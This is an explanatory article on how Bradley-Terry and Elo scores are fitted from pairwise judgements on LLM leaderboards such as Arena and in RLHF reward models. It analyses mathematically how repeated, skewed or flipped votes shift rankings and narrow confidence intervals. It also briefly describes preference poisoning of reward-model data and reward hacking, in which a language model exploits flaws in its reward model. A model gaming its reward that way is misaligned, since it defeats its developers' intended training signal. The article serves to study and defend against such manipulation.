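# How repeated or skewed comparisons distort scores learned from pairwise judgements, and how to limit it

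## How pairwise judgements become scores, and where they can be influenced

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two items is better than the other. Statistical methods for turning these judgements into numerical scores go back almost a century. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) now train their models with scores learned from people's preferences between answers, and public leaderboards rank the finished models in much the same way. Chess federations rate players from game results, treating each win as a judgement in favour of the winner. The accuracy of the scores depends on the sample of comparisons, so someone who can repeat comparisons, choose which ones take place or add competitors can move the scores away from what a fair sample would give.

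Arena is a leaderboard that ranks language models by visitors' votes. It began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and later became a company, known for a time as LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they use this format because it is hard to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard, and much easier to ask each of them which of two answers is better. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. To rank the models, Arena has to convert these votes into one score per model.

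### The Bradley-Terry model

Most systems use the same formula. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces it to Zermelo in 1929; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it carries their names. Every item has a score $s$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

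The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and no finite gap gives 100%. Equivalently, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Leaderboards and chess federations print the same gap on a stretched scale, in Elo points, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of Bradley-Terry score is therefore $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7 points. A 100-point lead gives $1/(1 + 10^{-100/400})$, about a 64% chance of winning, so the weaker side still wins more than one time in three. Arena describes its own conversion as multiplying the fitted scores by 400 and adding 1,000, and calls the step purely cosmetic. (Multiplying by 400 gives Elo points only if the fitted scores are exponents of 10 to begin with. For exponents of $e$ the right multiplier is 173.7.)

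To find the scores, a fitting program needs a measure of how badly a given set of scores explains the votes. The standard measure is the log-loss. Let $p_n$ be the predicted probability that the first item wins comparison $n$, and let $y_n$ be 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. Then the total loss is

$$L = -\sum_n \left[\, y_n \ln p_n + (1 - y_n) \ln (1 - p_n) \,\right]$$

When one item leads by 100 Elo points, a win for the favourite adds 0.45 to the loss and an upset adds 1.02. The best-fitting scores minimise the total loss. They are also the maximum-likelihood scores, under which the observed votes are most probable. If there are only two items and A wins 64 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(64/36) = 0.575$, or 100 Elo points. A tie usually counts as half a win for each item.

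With more items there is no such shortcut, but an equation in Newman's derivation implies that, at the best fit, each item's actual number of wins equals the number the scores predict, given which items it was compared with and how often. This condition depends only on counts, so ten votes from one person have the same effect as ten votes from ten people. No finite score satisfies the condition for an item that has never lost, which is one reason to add regularisation, a penalty on large scores.

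The votes determine only the differences between scores, because adding 50 points to every score on a leaderboard changes none of the predictions. Whoever fits the scores therefore has to choose the zero by convention, for instance by setting one model's score to 0. A score of 1,300 has meaning only within the pool of competitors that produced it. Someone who wants one model to overtake another can raise the first model's score or lower the second's by the same amount, with the same effect on which ranks higher.

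### Reward models, leaderboards and player ratings

A leaderboard has few items and many votes on each. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an Arena data set of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. That is plenty of data for estimating a single score for each model.

A reward model has to score any response an LLM might write, and the number of possible responses is unlimited. A typical training set compares each response with one other response, once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that this is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response, and separate scores would not cover new responses anyway. Developers instead train a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. They use the loss above,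 with the network's outputs in place of the fitted scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models, the difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a human labeller prefers one response to the other.

The finished reward model is then used to train a language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes the usual sequence: annotators pick the better of two responses, a reward function is fitted to their picks, and the language model learns to write responses that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A single comparison here can affect many more scores than a vote on a leaderboard, because it changes the reward model's weights, which are used to score every response similar to those two, including responses no person has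 compared.

The lack of a fixed zero is a worse problem for reward models. Their comparisons are usually between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw reward as an absolute measure of value. It recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts held-out comparisons, how well calibrated its probabilities are, and how the model trained with it behaves.

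Player ratings differ from both because players change. A junior who was weak in January may be strong by June, so a score averaged over a whole career is of little use to an organiser who wants to know a player's current strength.

### Fitting everything at once or updating game by game

There are two ways to compute scores from comparisons. Batch fitting computes all the scores together from the whole set of comparisons. Online updating keeps a running score for each item. After each result or short period, it changes only the scores of the items compared, in proportion to how surprising the result was. Elo and its successor Glicko use online updating.

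Arena has used both methods. It started with Elo, but LMSYS, the research group that then ran it, noticed that the ratings varied considerably. The group first tried to tune the K-factor, the largest number of points that one game can move a rating, and then resorted to shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the results. In December 2023 it replaced online updating with a batch Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post on the change, gives two reasons. The site held the full history of votes, so it did not need a method designed for scattered chess clubs. Most of the models also do not change, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. The two methods produced nearly the same ranking, but the batch fit gave steadier ratings and more accurate error bars.

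The leaderboard's scores are still called "Elo", which causes some confusion. The open-source package that LMArena says powers all its leaderboards fits a Bradley-Terry model to the whole data set.

An online score never converges. Arena describes this as both a benefit and a drawback, because the score can follow changing results but never settles on the truth when there is a fixed truth to find. In a batch fit, fifty false votes count the same whether they arrived last year or this morning, and their influence shrinks only as honest votes accumulate. Under an online rule, false votes distort the score most right after they arrive, and later games reduce their effect, so an attacker can gain by timing them.

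### Repetition and skew

Comparisons can misrepresent what they are supposed to measure if they are repeated, so that the same pair, item or judge counts many times, or skewed, so that the pairs, prompts, judges or competitors are not representative.

Comparisons can be repeated or skewed without anyone intending it. The InstructGPT team asked labellers to rank between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt, and each ranking yields every possible pair, from 6 comparisons up to 36. These comparisons are not independent, because they share a prompt and a labeller. When the team shuffled them individually into the data set, a single pass over the data made the reward model overfit, that is, fit the quirks of its training examples at the expense of new ones. To fix this, the team processed all the comparisons from each prompt together as one unit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a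 book on the method, adds that without reweighting, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the loss because they generate more pairs.

Skew is harder to define because it depends on what the score is for. The Bradley-Terry formula does not hold exactly. If it did, an uneven choice of pairs would make some scores less precise but would not bias them. In practice, a model may beat a rival at programming and lose to it in Korean, so a single score is a compromise that depends on the mix of comparisons in the data. By January 2024, 77% of the conversations on Chatbot Arena were in English and 5% in Chinese, so the overall ranking was largely a ranking for English. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that a score pooled from many people's comparisons reflects how the data were sampled, which model of choice the analyst assumed and which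 loss the fit minimised, rather than a neutral human preference.

Arena corrects for skew in how often each pair of models is compared. Chiang and colleagues showed closely matched models together more often, because those pairs were the most uncertain, and then divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing its pair. The target is the scores that would result if every pair came up equally often. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says this reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is a fair claim about the choice of pairs, but the weights in the published formula depend only on the pair, so they don't correct for unusual prompts or voters. Adding models also changes the target, because "every pair" means every pair of models on the list. Reweighting also makes individual votes on rarely shown pairs more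 influential. If one pair comes up a tenth as often as another, each vote on it counts ten times as much.

### What an outsider can control

An outsider's power over the scores depends on which parts of the process are open:

- The label, meaning which item wins. A voter or a paid annotator can report a preference they do not hold, and someone with access to the stored data can reverse other people's.
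- The pair. Arena draws the two models itself, but a visitor can leave without voting when the draw is of no use.
- The prompt. Chatbot Arena deliberately presets none, to collect varied and realistic questions. A visitor can therefore ask only about subjects in which a favoured model is strong, and then vote with complete honesty.
- The number of judgements. Arena's *FAQ* invites users to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. The early figures come to fewer than three votes per person, though an average says little about the heaviest voters. Outside analysts cannot look for them either: *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it analyses do not identify the voter, so one person may have cast several of the votes.
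- The set of competitors. Developers submit the models, and Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, lets them test several unreleased variants before making one public.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) distinguishes three ways to change the data: dropping a comparison, adding one, and flipping a result, which it treats as a drop plus an addition of the opposite result. An ordinary voter can only add comparisons. The voter with the least control over an addition picks the pair but has to accept the result that the current scores predict, which is closer to biased data collection than to fraud. The voter with the most control picks both the pair and the winner. An estimate of how many votes it takes to move a ranking means little unless we know which kind of control it assumes.

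Reward hacking is a separate problem that can arise even when nobody has altered the comparisons. Training pushes a language model towards responses that its reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) identifies one cause in the way developers build reward models from an already trained language model. The reward can depend on patterns in the inherited representation that have nothing to do with why people preferred an answer. Skewed comparisons can also create this dependence. But reward hacking exploits a finished scoring function, while repetition and skew affect the comparisons used to learn that function, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

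### Why anyone would bother

The most obvious motive for influencing scores is commercial. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that a high rank affects which model users choose, publicity, funding decisions and eventually the developer's revenue. They also warn that if someone fills an arena with prompts that suit one model, and researchers later reuse those prompts to test new models offline, the later tests will favour similar models too.

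Arena's policy is also to share conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. In a press release about its funding, LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that use its evaluations to improve their models. The company sells evaluations, so it has an interest in making this claim, but if the claim is even roughly right, distorted votes can affect what developers build next as well as how their models rank today.

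A reward model's scores directly affect the language model's behaviour because it is trained on them. An attacker who inserts or relabels comparisons in the reward model's training set, which is known as preference poisoning, can change what the deployed language model does without having access to it.

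## What repetition does to scores fitted on all the data

A batch fit counts a repeated comparison as new evidence. The effect on a score depends on the comparisons already in the record. A single win can push a score to infinity, while a hundred extra wins added to a long, evenly matched record may raise it by only 32 Elo points.

### Records without a loss

Suppose items A and B have met $n$ times and A has won every time. Write $d$ for A's lead, $s_A - s_B$. Each win adds $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$ to the log-loss, so the total is

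$$L(d) = n \ln(1 + e^{-d})$$

At a lead of $d = 0$, each win adds 0.69 to the loss. At $d = 5$ it adds 0.007, and at $d = 10$ only 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the maximum-likelihood lead is infinite. Repeating the win $n$ times multiplies the loss by $n$ at every $d$, so the maximum-likelihood lead is the same after 1,000 wins as after one.

An item can also lose games and still have an infinite score. Ford worked out in 1957 exactly when this happens, and Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate his result for sports teams. The scores are all finite if and only if, however the teams are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other.

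For example, suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and the only game between the two pairs is a win for A over C. A has lost a game, but neither C nor D has beaten A or B, so the fit puts A and B infinitely far above C and D because of one game. A single win for D over B would make all four scores finite. Butler and Whelan show that when the condition fails, as it does without that win, A's fitted chance of beating B still lies between 0 and 1, while its chance of beating C becomes exactly 1.

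The condition is easier to check if you draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The scores are finite if you can follow the arrows from any item to any other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) uses the usual name for this property, strong connection. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that the condition rules out two problems. One is a pair of groups that have never been compared with each other, so the data can't determine their relative position. The other is an item with only wins or only losses, whose score can become infinite.

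A fitting program may not report either fault. Most programs improve the scores in small steps until the improvement becomes negligible or they reach a step limit. Butler and Whelan say that programs usually hit this limit because some of the scores have no finite value. The numbers the program then prints for those scores depend on when it stopped.

The stopping rule had a small effect on Arena's early leaderboard. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a forum thread about the ratings of 29 March 2024, eduagarcia asked why the published numbers differed slightly from those that the public code produced. The reply was that the solver had stopped a little early. The leaderboard was fitted to 511,252 votes without a penalty, and a stricter stopping rule moved Claude 3 Opus from 1254.64 to 1254.40. A quarter of a point hardly matters for a model with thousands of wins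 and losses, but the same kind of fit would have given a newcomer with three wins and no losses a large, arbitrary score.

Researchers sometimes deal with the problem by deleting items. Newman used records of contests among 66 vervet monkeys, three of which had to be removed before the rest formed a strongly connected network. Deleting items makes the fit possible, but it tends to remove those at the very top and bottom, which are often the ones a ranking is supposed to identify.

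### What a penalty changes

The usual remedy is regularisation. A common choice is to add $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given lead, the penalty on two items is smallest when their scores are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, which makes it $\lambda d^2/4$. Setting the slope of the loss plus the penalty to zero gives

$$\frac{n}{1 + e^{d}} = \frac{\lambda d}{2}$$

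The left side is the upward pull of the $n$ wins. Each win's pull equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite result, so a win that is already likely under the model has little effect. The right side is the penalty's pull back towards zero, which grows with the lead. The solution is finite for every $n$.

With $\lambda = 1$, one win gives a lead of about 0.67, or 117 Elo points. Ten wins give 2.13 (370 points), a hundred give 3.91 (680 points) and a thousand give 5.83 (about 1,010 points), less than nine times the effect of the first win. The left side of the equation contains $e^d$, so the lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of wins. Raising it by one unit takes a little more than $e$, or 2.7, times as many wins. After 100 straight wins, the next adds about 1.4 Elo points, and after 1,000 it adds 0.15.

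Only the ratio $n/\lambda$ affects the scores, so copying every row ten times has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker. The value of $\lambda$ can easily go unexamined. Clayton points out in a blog post that a Bradley-Terry fit is a form of logistic regression, and that Chatbot Arena's creators used the logistic regression routine in the programming library scikit-learn. By default, that routine applies a squared penalty with $\lambda = 1$. The maintainers of the March 2024 leaderboard had switched this penalty off.

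Other penalties give slightly different curves. Arena's published formula for an extended version of its score uses a penalty of $\lambda$ times the size of the scores rather than their squares, partly to make the solution unique when there are few votes. If size means the sum of absolute values, the pull towards zero is constant, and for two items with $\lambda = 1$ the lead stays at zero for the first two wins and is $\ln(n - 1)$ after that.

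Newman prefers a prior belief to a penalty. Before seeing any games, he assumes that a player's chance of beating the average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving each player two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. The fictitious results link every player to every other in both directions, so Ford's condition always holds.

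The table gives A's lead, in Bradley-Terry units, after $n$ wins and no losses under each of these rules.

| Wins | No penalty | Squared scores, $\lambda = 1$ | Absolute scores, $\lambda = 1$ | Newman's fictitious games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.67 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.13 | 2.20 | 2.76 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.91 | 4.60 | 4.78 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 5.83 | 6.91 | 6.97 |

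In the last two columns, each tenfold increase in wins eventually adds about 2.3 units, or 400 Elo points. The squared penalty reduces large leads a little more because its pull grows with the lead.

Fictitious games are easy to understand. A person reading a leaderboard can judge whether one imaginary win and one imaginary loss per model is reasonable much more easily than whether a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, objects that shrinking scores with a squared penalty can obscure the simple likelihood interpretation that draws people to these models. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) similarly adjusts the table of wins itself, so that the graph is always strongly connected.

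One-sided records are rare among established models on a large leaderboard but normal in reward-model training, where each pair of responses often appears only once. The neural network then has to limit the gap between their scores in other ways.

### Adding wins to a mixed record

Most manipulation of a leaderboard would add to a record that already has wins and losses. Suppose A has $w$ wins and $l$ losses against B, and someone adds $m$ wins for A. With only two items, the lead is still the logarithm of the odds:

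$$d = \ln \frac{w + m}{l}$$

This formula leaves out the penalty, which has little effect here. With 600 wins and 500 losses, a squared penalty with $\lambda = 1$ changes the lead by less than a tenth of an Elo point.

In a standard Bradley-Terry fit, repeating a comparison adds the same term to the loss again. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that repetition has "linear leverage", meaning that its influence is essentially linear in the amount of repetition until regularisation or finite-data effects dominate. They likewise expect the gap between the two scores to rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

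Under the formula, the first win added to a record of 500 wins and 500 losses raises the score by $1/500$ of a unit, or about 0.35 Elo points. If influence were linear, every later win would raise it by the same amount.

| Added wins | Actual gain in Elo points | Gain if influence were linear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 32 | 35 |
| 500 | 120 | 174 |
| 5,000 | 417 | 1,737 |

The linear rule is accurate for ten added wins and still a fair guide at 100, a tenth of the record. At 500 it overstates the gain by almost half, and at 5,000 by a factor of four. The claim holds for the loss at any fixed set of scores, and for small additions, but it fails for the scores themselves once the added wins are comparable in number to the existing ones. The claim's caveat about regularisation does not cover this failure, because this calculation uses none. Each added win raises the score by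 less than the one before because the earlier wins have already made it more probable under the model.

This matters at the scale of the experiments by Fleisig and colleagues, who added up to 10,000 votes to a data set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. An average model in that data set has roughly 3,600 comparisons. If it had won half of them and then received 10,000 extra wins, it would gain about 330 points if we treat the other models as one fixed opponent, compared with the 965 points predicted by the linear rule.

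Multiplying $w$, $l$ and $m$ by the same number leaves $d$ unchanged, so an attacker needs ten times as many votes to cause the same shift on a leaderboard ten times as large. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their data set from a quarter to twice the original and kept the manipulated share at about 10%, the boosts in rank stayed nearly constant for most of their attacks. This is not fully independent evidence for the arithmetic, because they made the larger data sets by resampling the original votes, which multiplies all the counts by about the same factor. Still, the arithmetic supports their conclusion that a larger leaderboard is safer only in proportion to its size.

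The formula also shows that the effect of a false vote depends on the size of the count it adds to. An extra win raises the lead by about $1/w$, and an extra loss lowers it by about $1/l$. If A has 990 wins and 10 losses, ten added wins raise its score by less than 2 Elo points, while ten added losses double the loss count and lower its score by 120 points. If A had 500 wins and 500 losses, the same drop would take 500 added losses. Upsets in lopsided pairs therefore move a score by far the most per vote, and a few careless votes there can distort it as much as a deliberate campaign elsewhere.

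Reversing a stored loss raises a score more than adding a win does, because it removes a loss as well as adding a win. If A has 500 wins and 500 losses, turning 100 of the losses into wins gives A a lead of $\ln(600/400)$, or 70 Elo points, while adding 100 wins gives 32. From this even record, each reversal also has a larger effect than the one before, and reversing all 500 losses would bring back the infinite lead. Someone with write access to the data therefore avoids the diminishing returns that limit an outsider who can only vote.

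### Copies make the scores look more certain

Repetition can do harm even when it leaves every score where it was. The standard error of a fitted lead, the typical size of its random error, is approximately

$$\text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1 - p)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent comparisons and $p$ is the fitted chance that A wins. With 100 comparisons split evenly, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.2, or 35 Elo points. If every row appears four times in the file, the program sees 400 comparisons and reports 0.1. Nobody has learned anything new about A or B, and the reported error has halved.

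Repeated rows can make an inconclusive result look conclusive. Suppose A beats B in 57 of 100 comparisons. A leads by 49 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about −20 to 118, so B could be the better item. If each row appears four times, the lead is still 49 points, but the interval narrows to between 15 and 83, and A seems clearly better.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a version of this formula for whole leaderboards. They give each comparison a weight, normally 1, and sum the weight times $p(1-p)$ over all of a model's comparisons. They use the inverse of that sum to approximate the variance of the model's score. Each copied row adds as much to the sum as the original, so including every row $c$ times divides the approximate variance by $c$ and the width of the interval by $\sqrt{c}$.

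The intervals on a real leaderboard are narrow enough for this to matter. In the example that LMArena prints for its ranking package, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 and a 95% interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53, about 6.5 points either way. If every vote appeared four times, the rating would stay the same but the interval would shrink to 3.2 points either way. The package computes its intervals from a formula, while Arena's older code used the bootstrap, which refits the scores on many random resamples of the votes. Neither method corrects for repeated votes by itself. A bootstrap that resamples single rows also treats copies as independent votes, so its intervals shrink in the same way.

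Exact copies are the extreme case. More often, one person judges many similar prompts according to the same taste, so the judgements are partly redundant. A standard formula from survey statistics says that if judgements come in groups of $k$ and any two in a group have correlation $\rho$, the true variance is $1 + (k - 1)\rho$ times what the simple formula gives. Four exact copies have $\rho = 1$, so the factor is 4, as above. Groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 have a factor of 2.8, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the one reported. A program can make this correction only if the data record which judgements belong to the same group.

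False precision can also affect which comparisons are collected next. Under a published version of LMArena's policy, a public model's chance of being sampled rises with its score and with the width of its confidence interval. With such a rule, copied votes that narrow a model's interval would also leave it with fewer of the new votes needed to correct its score.

### How a change in one pair reaches other items

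With more than two items, added votes also move the scores of items that took no part in them, because the fit has to keep every item's predicted wins equal to its actual wins. If someone adds wins for A over B, A's score rises and B's falls. If C has often been compared with B, C's old score and B's new, lower score together predict more wins for C than it actually has, so C's score has to fall too. An item that has often been compared with A rises for the opposite reason.

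Suppose four items form a line, D–A–B–C, and each neighbouring pair has been compared 1,000 times, with 500 wins each. All four scores are equal. Adding 100 wins for A over B moves A 32 Elo points ahead of B, as in the two-item case. D stays level with A, and C with B, because their records against those neighbours have not changed. D is therefore now 32 points ahead of C, although neither appears in any of the new votes.

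Other comparisons can reduce the change. Suppose C and D have also met 1,000 times, with 500 wins each, so that the line becomes a ring. There are now two routes from A to B, and the longer one consists of three pairs with even records. The fit can't match all four pairs exactly, so it puts A 24 points ahead of B instead of 32, with 8 points between each pair of neighbours on the longer route. D still gains 8 points on C with no new evidence about either.

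How much each pair resists depends on how many comparisons it has and how close they are. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how tightly the data fix the scores. For a Bradley-Terry model it is a weighted version of the comparison graph. Leaving aside a constant, the weight of the link between items $i$ and $j$ is

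$$n_{ij}\, p_{ij}\,(1 - p_{ij})$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times they have met. A thousand even comparisons give a link of weight 250. A thousand comparisons that one side wins 99% of the time give a weight of 9.9, about 25 times less. A group of models that has met the rest of the leaderboard only in lopsided pairs is therefore weakly attached to it, and a few upsets can move the whole group up or down together. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a matrix of this kind to estimate the influence of each vote without refitting the scores.

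The same matrix helps predict whether a planned set of comparisons will give finite scores. Bong and Rinaldo divide it by the total number of comparisons, $n$, and use its second-smallest eigenvalue, which is zero when the graph falls into separate pieces and larger when the graph is well connected. If this eigenvalue is at least $2 \ln k / n$ for $k$ items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{k}$, or 10% for 400 items. Repeating comparisons within a pair that is already well connected does little to raise the eigenvalue when other parts of the graph are weakly connected. A smaller number of comparisons between those weakly connected parts would do more to keep the scores finite and make them harder to move.

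## How game-by-game updates turn repeated wins into rating points

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, uses one game at a time and keeps no record except the ratings. Let $R$ be a player's rating before a game, $R_{\text{opp}}$ the opponent's rating, and $S$ the result: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected score $E$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of winning, written in Elo points, and the K-factor $K$ sets the size of the change:

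$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = R + K\,(S - E)$$

With $K = 32$, a win over an equal adds 16 points. A win over someone 400 points weaker adds 2.9, and a loss to the same player subtracts 29.1. If both players have the same K-factor, the loser's rating falls by as much as the winner's rises.

A batch fit estimates ratings from all the recorded games together. Elo adjusts ratings once after each game, so the final rating depends on the step size, the starting rating and the order of play.

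### Beating the same opponent again and again

Suppose a player starts at 1500 and wins every game, with $K = 32$. In the second column of the table, each game is against a new opponent rated 1500. In the last column, every game is against the same opponent, who also starts at 1500 and whose rating falls with each loss.

| Wins | Points gained, opponent always at 1500 | Value of the next win | Points gained, loser's rating falls too |
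|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15.3 | 16 |
| 10 | 131 | 10.2 | 110 |
| 100 | 490 | 1.8 | 308 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 0.18 | 512 |

Each win adds fewer points than the one before because the growing rating gap makes the result less surprising. After 100 wins, the player's expected score is 94%, so another win adds only 6% of $K$.

At the start, each win is worth about $K/2$, so $n$ wins add a little less than $Kn/2$ points. For longer runs, treat the growth as continuous and write $x$ for the lead divided by 173.7. Then

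$$x + e^{x} \approx 1 + \frac{Kn}{173.7}$$

This comes within 3 points of every entry in the second column. $K$ and $n$ appear only as a product, so halving the K-factor roughly doubles the number of wins needed to reach a given rating. Twenty wins at $K = 16$, or 32 wins at $K = 10$, give 130 points, almost the same as ten wins at $K = 32$. Once the lead is large, $e^x$ dominates the left side and growth becomes logarithmic, so ten times as many wins add a little over 400 points. A batch fit with a penalty behaves similarly. Elo has no penalty, but the rating stays finite because it starts at a finite number and moves in limited steps.

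When the loser's rating falls too, the gap initially widens twice as fast, so the gains shrink sooner. After 1,000 games the two players are 1,025 points apart, and the winner has gained half of that. Two friends therefore can't produce a very high rating by staging games against each other, though the first hundred games would still gain one of them 308 points. To get close to the figures in the second column, a player needs a supply of opponents whose ratings have not yet dropped.

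A rating built this way falls quickly if the player goes on to play honest games. At 1990, a single loss to a 1500-rated opponent lowers the rating by 30 points, about as much as the previous 15 or 16 wins added. If the player's true level is 1500, around 20 honest games against 1500-rated opponents remove half of the 490 extra points on average. An inflated Elo rating therefore lasts longest when the player stops playing or plays only the same opponents who let them win.

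### The same games in a different order

Because recent games count for more, two players with identical records can end up with different ratings. With $K = 32$, a player who starts at 1500 and plays 20 games against 1500-rated opponents ends at 1548 after ten losses followed by ten wins, but at 1452 if the wins come first. A batch fit would give the player the same rating as the opponents in both cases.

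For a language model, whose ability does not change between votes, this difference is pure error. To measure it, *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues) simulated 1,000 votes between two models, giving the first a fixed probability of winning, then replayed them in up to 10,000 random orders, resetting both ratings to 1400 each time. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, its rating was stable. When its true advantage was close to zero, a single order often put the wrong model ahead. Larger K-factors, tested from 1 to 64, made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders mostly removed the problem.

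Under the update rule, once the ratings of two items of fixed strength have settled, the gap between them keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{173.7\,K}$ points. At $K = 32$ that is about 75 points, however many games the items have played. A 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 7 points, a 55% win rate to 35 and a 60% win rate to 70, so the ratings can easily put two close items in the wrong order. A batch fit to games between evenly matched items has a standard error of 75 points with about 22 games, but only 11 points with 1,000.

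A very small K-factor reduces the fluctuation but can leave ratings too close to their arbitrary starting point. Boubdir and colleagues ran a test with three models in which A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. These win rates imply ratings of about 1530, 1339 and 1332. With $K = 16$, the average ratings over 100 orders were 1526, 1341 and 1333. With $K = 1$ they were 1496, 1343 and 1361, which puts C above B. Boubdir and colleagues suggest that the updates were too slow, which is consistent with these ratings, since A had not finished rising from the starting value of 1400 and C had not finished falling from it.

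Real votes showed a similar pattern. Claude-1 won 59% of its decided votes against Claude-2.1 on Chatbot Arena, and it stayed ahead at different K-factors and when ratings were averaged over different numbers of vote orders. Two versions of GPT-4 split their votes 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile in a single order but steadier when averaged over 100 or 10,000. Boubdir and colleagues also recommended using at least 100 orders in the 2023 version of the paper, which used human judgements of smaller models instead of Arena votes.

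Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Ranking Unraveled*. They found Elo rankings unstable even after more than 1,000 orders and advise against using Elo for language models at all. Averaging over 100 orders at $K = 32$ cuts a 75-point fluctuation to about 7.5 points, which is still as large as the rating lead that corresponds to a 51% win rate. The two results can therefore be reconciled, since 100 orders may be enough for models that differ clearly but too few for a leaderboard with many near-ties.

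Elo did well in one test by Daynauth and colleagues, who fitted several methods to three quarters of 244,978 Arena comparisons among 57 models and predicted the number of wins in the remaining quarter. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Elo scored 0.90, Glicko (which also tracks how uncertain each rating is) 0.88 and Bradley-Terry 0.82. On a smaller data set with evenly distributed pairs, all three scored 0.87 or 0.88. They attribute the low Bradley-Terry score to the uneven pairing of models on Arena, and cite GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, as a model whose strength the fit overestimated. That explanation is doubtful, because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total number of wins in its own data, and 16,000 games should be plenty to estimate a model's strength. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the steadier method always predicts better.

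Stability mattered more to Arena's maintainers. Chiang and colleagues wanted a K-factor small enough to keep the ratings stable and large enough for a new model to climb quickly, but tuning could not fully achieve both. Before the switch, they steadied the scores by shuffling the order of play, but they also calculated confidence intervals from the spread across the shuffles. These intervals were too wide because the spread included fluctuation caused by the order of play, which is unrelated to how much evidence the votes contain.

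Batch fitting also has a drawback, because it assumes that each competitor stays the same. When Arena switched to batch fitting, its maintainers split GPT-4, previously a single entry, into its March and June 2023 versions, which scored 1201 and 1152. They could not tell whether the model had become worse or the voters and prompts had changed, so they put the March version back online to collect new votes. If a company changes a model without renaming it, a batch fit would average the old and new versions together.

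### The 400-point rule in chess

Under Elo, the points gained from repeated wins shrink toward zero only if the expected score can approach 100%. For many years FIDE, the international chess federation, kept the expected score below that by counting any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400. FIDE takes expected scores from a table in which a 400-point gap means 92%, slightly more than the 91% that the formula above gives. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, who notes that a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 therefore always gained at least $10 \times 0.08 = 0.8$ points for a win.

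With the cap, a player's rating grows linearly with the number of wins over much weaker players. A hundred such wins add 80 points and a thousand add 800, whatever rating the winner has already reached. Without the cap, the ordinary formula gives 0.1 points for a win over someone 800 points weaker, and each further win adds less as the winner's rating rises.

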